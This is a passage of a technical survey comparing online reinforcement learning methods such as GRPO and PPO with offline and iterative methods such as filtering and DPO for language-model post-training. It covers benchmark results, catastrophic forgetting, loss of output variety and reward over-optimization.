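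Reinforced self-training (ReST) usually generates new training data less often than online reinforcement learning does. As *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024) summarizes it, a "Grow" step samples a large dataset from the current policy, and several "Improve" steps then reuse that dataset. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies this to one round of generation and one round of training per iteration.

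The effect of choosing the best of n responses is easy to calculate. Suppose a share q of the policy's responses score below a given response, and there are no ties. Selection then multiplies that response's probability by

$$n\,q^{\,n-1}$$

When n is 4, a median response becomes half as likely, and one that beats 90% of the others becomes about 2.9 times as likely. No response can become more than four times as likely, so a single round can't move the policy very far.

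Further rounds compound the effect. If each round learns its target exactly, a second round of best-of-four training matches the best of 16 samples from the original model, and a third matches the best of 64. Three rounds take 12 samples per training example, while reaching the same policy directly from the original model would take 64. Drawing new responses from the updated model each round would therefore save a lot of sampling, even with a pure imitation loss.

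Best-of-n distillation (BOND), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, aims at the same best-of-n distribution as RAFT. It combines the forward and reverse KL divergences, so unlike RAFT it is not pure imitation.

### Filtering comes close to GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared filtering with several other online methods on mathematics. The policy wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems per iteration, and a program checked them. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks:

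| Method | Pushes wrong answers down? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | No | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Yes | 48.8 | not reported |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ adds to RAFT PPO's clipped correction for responses sampled from a slightly older version of the model. It achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 95% on Llama, while plain RAFT achieved 88% and 84%. With the correction but no clipping, RAFT did worse than it did with neither.

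Xiong and colleagues report tuning the batch sizes and learning rate of every method, including the online ones, although they ran iterative DPO in separate code.

A more serious concern is that they measured accuracy by averaging over 16 answers sampled at temperature 1. A model can score higher on that measure just by becoming less random or by formatting its answers properly. Chaudhry (2026) found in *Is it RL or Data?* that rewarding a model for stating any explicit final answer, right or wrong, raised its sampled accuracy from 42.5% to 60.3%. The same training lowered its accuracy from 67.3% to 63.7% when the model always chose its most likely token. Some of the large gains in the table may therefore have little to do with better reasoning. But GRPO could benefit from the same effects, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the near tie.

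The tie is less surprising than it looks, because imitating fresh correct answers is already a form of policy gradient. Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]$$

The average update from imitating the correct samples points in the direction that raises accuracy fastest. Subtracting a constant baseline from the rewards adds a push against wrong answers, called the negative gradient, but leaves this average unchanged. The negative gradient therefore mainly affects the noise in the updates, at least while the samples come from the current model and every correct answer has the same weight.

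That noise may explain why GRPO overtook RAFT++ later in training. RAFT++ learned faster at first, then slowed markedly at around iteration 100. Its policy's entropy had fallen much faster than GRPO's, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the loss of exploration.

Suppose a model can solve a problem in two correct ways and uses each half the time. Four samples will split unevenly 62.5% of the time, and imitating them then makes the more frequent solution even more likely. These changes cancel on average, but in any one run the policy can drift until it almost never produces one of the solutions. GRPO makes no update here because all four answers are correct and receive the same reward. Allowing larger increases in token probabilities before clipping kept RAFT++'s entropy steadier on Llama and improved its later results.

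Xiong and colleagues also examined why GRPO beats plain REINFORCE, which in their version gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. Dropping every problem on which all four answers were wrong helped most. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage is ignoring such problems. This explanation is probably incomplete, because subtracting the group's average reward also cancels the update on those problems, yet that change alone did not improve the reward.

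### How much comes from refreshing?

An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* separates refreshing from the choice of loss more directly. Starting from a 1.3B model already fine-tuned on mathematics, the developers compared three methods:

- Offline filtering imitated correct answers from the starting model.
- Online filtering imitated correct answers from the current policy.
- GRPO also sampled from the current policy, but had a negative gradient.

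Online and offline filtering did about equally well early on, when the policy still resembled its starting point. Later, online filtering was clearly better. Both runs used the same loss and checker, so this is good evidence that refreshing the samples helps even without a negative gradient.

GRPO did better still, but the reason is harder to identify. The filtering runs used the checker directly, while GRPO used graded scores from a reward model trained on the checker's judgments. GRPO also had a negative gradient, and either the scores or the gradient could have produced the improvement. The developers plot the results but don't tabulate them, so the sizes of both improvements are uncertain.

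Chaudhry provides numbers from a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on a synthetic task that involves filtering and counting integers. The problems in the main comparison were 73 that the base model solved on some but not all of eight attempts. Accuracy is on 300 new problems, averaged over three seeds for the trained models:

| Training | Responses come from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.3% |
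| Filtering, one round | Starting model | 66.9% |
| Filtering, three rounds | Latest model at each round | 70.1% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | Current policy at every step | 77.8% |

Tuning favoured filtering in this comparison, because Chaudhry ran 27 trials to choose settings for one-round filtering but took GRPO's recipe largely from earlier work without a search. GRPO sampled more responses here, but it also led by 8 to 9 points on two other sets of problems where both methods sampled the same number. GRPO's responses often hit the length limit and were marked wrong, so the true gap may be larger.

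Three rounds of filtering recovered about 30% of the gap. The rest could be due to GRPO's more frequent sampling of new responses, its negative gradient, or both. Filtering new responses at every step would help separate these causes, and Xiong and colleagues' results suggest it would do much better than three rounds. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict theirs, but it does show that one round of filtering is a poor substitute for online training on this task.

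### A fixed dataset that matched online training

Offline training has come close to online training in a few of the cases described above, such as the two-word summaries. Distilling a reward model's judgments closed about half the gap. Liu and colleagues matched online training using a fixed set of other models' responses, by moving the reference model and clipping token probability ratios.

The comparison controls the data well. The online and offline runs used the same prompts and number of examples, and the same reward model, ArmoRM, scored both sets of responses. The improvement over ordinary offline training also held for a 27B model and for other model families. With the GRPO loss, online training took over 12 times as long as ordinary offline training, while the modified offline version took about twice as long.

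The clipping partly filters tokens, because a token stops contributing to the gradient once its probability ratio leaves the permitted range. This happens more often with responses that were unlikely to begin with, so the policy learns less from them.

The result depends heavily on having suitable data, since training worked much less well on the quarter of responses that were least likely under the starting model. Their average log-probability per token ranged from −1.03 to −0.36, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 36% to 70%. In the other three quarters, the typical token probability was above 70%. Other models had written these responses, but most were close to what the starting model might have written. Developers can check how likely the responses are under the starting model before training, without generating anything.

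It is less clear that the tie would hold on other tasks. In a mathematics experiment with a 1.5B Qwen model, Liu and colleagues sampled new answers every 64 steps instead of every step. Their run with a modified loss and the fully online run both reached 59.3% on MATH500. The modified run generated answers far less often, but it was still semi-online. Updating the reference at every step had worked for chat but made training collapse here, so they had to update it every 12 to 24 steps. They also had to adjust the learning rate or the limit on gradient size for their modified losses, so matching online training takes some tuning.

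### Research agents trained offline

For an agent that searches the web, sampling during training also means paying for searches and waiting for pages to load. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that such agents don't need online reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 research attempts by proprietary models, using only attempts that reached the right answer and passed other quality checks. They then had the resulting model attempt each task several times, scored the attempts with an AI judge, and trained the model with DPO on 21,000 pairs of good and bad attempts.

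The table compares the result with agents trained by online reinforcement learning (RL), using six benchmarks of web research and difficult questions:

| Agent | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench | WebWalkerQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT only | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker 8B, SFT and DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer 8B, with RL | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
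| WebSailor-v2 30B, SFT only | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
| WebSailor-v2 30B, with RL | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

OffSeeker and WebExplorer each win three benchmarks, and their averages are nearly equal. But the agents learned from different data, so this comparison doesn't show what online training would have added to OffSeeker. WebSailor-v2 gives a better idea of what online training can add, because the same agent was tested before and after RL. It gained between 6.7 and 15.8 points from RL, while OffSeeker gained between 1.0 and 3.9 from DPO. DeepDive, a 9B agent, however, gained 3 points from RL on one of its three benchmarks and almost nothing on the other two.

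Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on an 8B model after SFT, but only for 50 steps and mainly to measure the cost. The searches cost about $350, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. They did not tune GRPO to compete with DPO, so the paper lacks the comparison that would test their claim.

Their estimate of zero search costs for offline training also leaves out the cost of creating the data. The tasks needed 11.2 tool calls on average, so 33,000 attempts would involve about 370,000 calls. At their assumed price of $1 per thousand searches, this would cost about $370 if every call were a search, before counting any discarded attempts. Unlike the searches from an online run, though, the offline data can be reused by other developers.

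OffSeeker is good evidence that a small team can build a competitive agent from a strong model's attempts and one round of the agent's own attempts, but much weaker evidence that further online training would not help.

### Why Llama 3 used DPO

Meta's developers chose DPO for a much larger model. They also tried PPO, but they report in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on IFEval, which tests how well models follow precise instructions.

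Llama 3's developers repeated their post-training process six times, collecting comparisons of responses from recent models in each round, although people often describe Llama 3 as an offline success and the RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* notes that it used no online RL. In each round, people compared responses from two of the latest models, and the developers trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. The best available model then generated 10 to 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one for supervised fine-tuning. Finally, the developers applied DPO, mainly using the newest comparisons, which they say were closer to what the current policy would generate.

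This is iterative training by the definitions used here. Each round also added new human judgments, so it isn't evidence about why sampling helps when the preferences are fixed.

The developers also modified the DPO loss. They added an imitation term on the preferred responses, partly to stop the probability of those responses from falling. They also excluded formatting tokens from the DPO loss, because these tokens appear in both responses and the loss would push their probability up and down at once. Including them sometimes led to repetitive endings or responses that stopped abruptly.

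The developers published no scores or settings for PPO, which weakens this evidence because readers can't tell how well they tuned it. Still, they had good reason to care about the result because they were choosing a method for a 405B model. Compute matters more at that size, so a method that is slightly worse per update could still be the better choice if it uses less compute.

Meta changed its approach for Llama 4, using light supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then online RL, then light DPO. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), too much SFT and DPO had restricted exploration during the online stage and led to worse results, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. This makes Llama 3 a poor precedent for training on problems with checkable answers, though DPO may still have been the right choice for Llama 3 itself, whose preference data were mostly general English conversation.

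### When is a simpler method likely to be enough?

Simpler methods do best when the starting model already writes good responses fairly often. In Chaudhry's experiment, the base model was right 92% of the time on easy problems, and every method scored between 92% and 97%. On hard problems, the base model was right 29% of the time. Accuracy was 23% to 30% after one round of filtering and 41% to 58% after GRPO, depending on the training problems.

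A model trained on filtered answers learns little from hard problems, partly because filtering keeps few correct answers to them. In the mixed-difficulty set, a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept. GRPO counteracts this imbalance by giving correct answers more weight when they are rare. In a group of eight answers, a single correct one gets a weight of 2.65, but if seven are correct, each gets 0.38. Developers could reduce the imbalance in filtering by keeping at most a few answers per problem.

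Delta learning is a partial exception, because a fixed pair of weak responses can teach a useful contrast even when neither is worth imitating.

The filter also has to be reliable. Llama 3's developers found that training the 405B model on its own code solutions did not help and could make it worse. They got useful data by testing the solutions, having the model revise those that failed, and keeping only the dialogues that ended in a pass. A filter can also be too strict. When an earlier Llama 3 model judged code for correctness and style, keeping only perfect scores initially lowered benchmark results, mainly because it removed too many difficult prompts. The developers reversed the drop by revising answers to the hardest problems until they passed.

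Short training also favours simpler methods. Offline filtering kept pace only early in training in *DeepSeekMath*, and RAFT++ lost its lead over GRPO in longer runs. But switching to GRPO later doesn't guarantee further progress. *PhysProver* (2026), which trains a model to prove physics theorems, ran GRPO after filtering and used the same prompts for both stages. Accuracy was 35.6% before and after GRPO, with fluctuations in between that the paper attributes to noise. It suggests the second stage may need new prompts.

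Some recent systems combine filtering with online reinforcement learning. *ReST-RL* (2025) uses rewards to select promising partial solutions, then trains online on newly sampled endings, and reports better coding results than ordinary GRPO. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for physical tasks, uses filtering between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four solutions to each problem, and a fresh copy of the pretrained model learns from the best ones before the second stage. Filtering extends what the model learned in the first stage to many more problems, using less compute than online training.

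## Does on-policy training forget less or lose variety?

The comparisons so far mostly score a model on the task it was trained for. But the model uses the same weights for every task, so training also changes its behaviour on other tasks. It can lose abilities, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. It can also start giving nearly the same answer each time it sees the same prompt, or keep improving on its training objective after the actual quality of its answers has begun to fall.

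### Reinforcement learning forgets less than imitation

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared RL with SFT on four tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7B robot-control model to pick up a can. The language-model RL runs used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT runs imitated correct answers from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

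A method that learns less will usually forget less, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method could reach. As performance on the new task improved, scores on six unrelated benchmarks barely changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply in the mathematics runs. SFT showed the same trade-off in models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

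Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, on MMLU (general-knowledge questions) or on Countdown, which asks for an equation that reaches a target number. They then tested it on the other two tasks, MATH and two safety datasets. SFT imitated correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points:

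| Model and trained task | SFT: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
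| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

Some of these drops probably reflect changed habits more than lost knowledge. After SFT on Countdown, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 0.0%. A model that answered every request with an equation would score that badly even if it could still chat. Chen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a little retraining or a carefully chosen prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost.

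### Why a model's own samples lead to a nearby solution

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style 40% of the time, correctly in an unfamiliar style 10% of the time, and wrongly the other 50%. Many policies would be right every time, but some are much further from the starting model than others:

| | Usual style | Unfamiliar style | Wrong | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
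| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Matches its own correct answers | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Matches a teacher who always uses the unfamiliar style | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.30 |

Discarding the model's wrong answers leaves the ratio between the two correct styles at 4 to 1. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this filtered distribution is always the fully correct distribution closest to the original in KL divergence. They also prove that policy-gradient training ends at the closest correct policy the model can represent, provided that each step fits the filtered distribution exactly and the set of possible policies meets a geometric condition.

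Ordinary training takes small steps, which don't meet that condition. If each response has its own score, the usual style gains faster because it appears in more of the samples. When accuracy reaches 99%, the usual style has 96% of the probability and the unfamiliar style has 3%. The KL divergence is then about 0.77, so the policy is still fairly close to where it started, but it has almost lost one of its two correct styles. Learning from its own samples can therefore protect a model's old abilities while reducing its variety.

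Chen and colleagues used a simulation to test whether reinforcement learning's mode-seeking makes it abandon old abilities faster than SFT does. One bell curve stood for old knowledge and another for the new task. When the policy was a single curve, it had to leave the old knowledge behind, and the RL-like objective caused slightly more forgetting. When the policy had two curves, the RL-like objective moved one to the new task and left the other nearly unchanged, while the SFT-like objective took probability from the curve covering old knowledge. A language model is presumably closer to the two-curve case. But RL also began to cause forgetting in the simulation when the new task was far enough from anything the policy already did.

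### Does distance from the starting model predict forgetting?

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on how far the model moves on the new task, whatever the training method. They measure the KL divergence of the starting model from the trained one, which is the opposite direction to the usual penalty. In a small image classifier, a curve fitted to this distance explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight change explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

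The researchers also calculated the correct labels closest to what the classifier already predicted and used them for supervised training, a test that would be impractical for a language model. This caused even less forgetting than RL, so sampling is not the only way to find a solution close to the original model.

Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. When Llama 3.2 1B trained on MMLU, imitating the correct answers it gave before training changed it less than imitating the 70B model (a KL divergence of 39 against 48) but caused more forgetting (34.6 points against 28.9).

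The explanation based on nearby solutions doesn't easily account for that result, because a model's own filtered answers are the closest correct target. The model seems to have overshot that target. The SFT loss can keep falling as the model memorizes the exact wording of a few fixed answers per prompt. When training instead uses fresh samples and a reward of 1 or 0, the average update shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. I suspect this shrinking update matters as much as the choice of target.

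### Is sampling the cause?

There is fairly strong evidence that on-policy sampling helps explain why RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Removing GRPO's KL penalty hardly changed how much the models forgot, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. Negative gradients weren't necessary either. With a reward of 1 or 0, REINFORCE trains the model only on its own correct answers, yet Qwen improved slightly more on Countdown with this method than with SFT, without harm to its other abilities. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that this form of REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO on the chemistry task.

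In their most direct test, Chen and colleagues kept the imitation loss but had the model generate new answers to train on at the start of each epoch. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers, with little or no forgetting, whereas training only on the starting model's answers caused a lot of forgetting. That second run repeated the same data for two epochs, so repetition may explain part of the difference. Still, generating new answers once an epoch takes much less compute than sampling at every step.

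These results don't show that online DPO forgets less than offline DPO, because both studies mainly compare RL with SFT, on tasks where a program can check the result. In the one exception, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model on chemistry with SimPO, an offline preference method, and it forgot roughly as much as it did with SFT. But the good and bad training answers all came from other models, and SimPO has no reference policy, so offline DPO on a model's own answers might forget less.

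Studies from 2026 suggest that offline DPO often causes little forgetting. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with up to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data, then measured changes across 28 benchmarks. SFT did the most damage. DPO did less, and partly restored lost abilities when applied after SFT. The two methods used different data, and the models may have learned different amounts from each, so this isn't a controlled comparison of the loss functions. Still, it means that the difference in forgetting between RL and SFT can't be used to estimate the difference between online and offline preference training.

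*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that learned new facts through further pretraining and then a variant of DPO. The model's average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.071, but only 0.008 of that drop came from the preference stage. Half the data in that stage were general preference pairs, which helped protect the model's other abilities.

The loss can also affect forgetting. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) reports less forgetting in reasoning training after replacing DPO's objective with one that classifies each response separately. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model trained to code on its own attempts, with guidance from a self-teacher, forgot less than one trained to imitate the teacher's successful answers. The two methods differed in both the source of the responses and the loss, so the result supports on-policy training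 but doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

### Better on new inputs, but less varied

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT, PPO and best-of-16 sampling on 7B LLaMA models. PPO beat SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. When models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles, all three methods lost about the same amount of quality, so PPO kept its lead. On multi-step instructions, which were further from the training data, PPO lost much less quality than SFT.

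To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. PPO's summaries of the same post were much more alike than SFT's in wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts how often outputs contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The researchers also saw no meaningful difference in the instruction-following models, though their measures suit short outputs better. PPO also made summaries of different posts slightly more alike.

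Kirk and colleagues found that strengthening the KL penalty lowered both quality and variety, even though the penalty keeps the policy closer to the more varied SFT model.

Their experiment can't show that sampling caused the loss of variety, because PPO also uses a reward model and a different loss. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model, and on two of the three measures its summaries of different posts were at least as varied as SFT's, so the reward model alone doesn't explain PPO's result. Part of the effect may come from the objective, because a low beta concentrates the optimal policy on the highest-scoring responses. Offline DPO is designed to approximate that same policy.

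Later work suggests that the loss function affects variety even when sampling stays the same. In online mathematics runs by Zhu and colleagues, training only on correct solutions narrowed the range of problems the model could solve when given many attempts, while training only on mistakes did not. Online training can therefore preserve a model's range of solutions if the loss function doesn't keep reinforcing the most common ones.

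*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) tests both on-policy and off-policy DPO. It suggests that pressure to explore could make a model forget other modes, and that training on a fixed dataset may avoid that pressure. This hypothesis is meant to explain one set of results, and the small example above shows that a policy can lose a mode without any deliberate exploration.

The choice of measure also complicates comparisons. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and of whole outputs differently. It is still unknown whether online DPO loses more variety than offline DPO at the same quality. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy in both online and offline runs, but the two sets of measurements aren't comparable.

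### Over-optimization with and without a reward model

Offline methods can be trained for too long even though they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tests DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarization, using Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of beta. As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most 6.9B runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch, so repeated data can't have caused the decline. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and IPO was the loss most resistant to deterioration.

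Developers can't easily tell from the training statistics when the win rate has peaked. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate. DPO tends to exploit length, but penalizing length didn't prevent the decline.

The paper traces the problem to responses missing from the data, as in the earlier example of a drifted policy with the same DPO loss as the optimum. It also shows that training can reach such policies. In a toy task, the researchers trained a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. The network moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data under all three losses.

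Online training would sample and score those sequences, which helps only if the scores are right. In the three-response example with beta at 1, response c has a true reward of 0. If the reward model scores c correctly, the optimal policy writes it 6% of the time. If the reward model wrongly scores it 3, that share rises to 55% and the average true reward falls to 0.33, below the untrained model's 0.45. Gao and colleagues found that the constants in their over-optimization curves change smoothly with the reward model's size, so this risk depends partly on how large a reward model developers can use.

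A reliable check can make the online method much safer. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compares offline DPO with GRPO at four strengths of KL penalty. When the KL penalty was weak, DPO often broke the required output format. GRPO kept to the format because each violation earned a reward of −1. The format reward gave GRPO explicit information about formatting, so the comparison doesn't show how on-policy sampling would have performed without it.

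Over-optimization happens in both online and offline training, so sampling isn't its root cause. Online training reached higher peak performance in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but new samples did more harm than good when Zhang and colleagues corrupted nearly half the preference labels.
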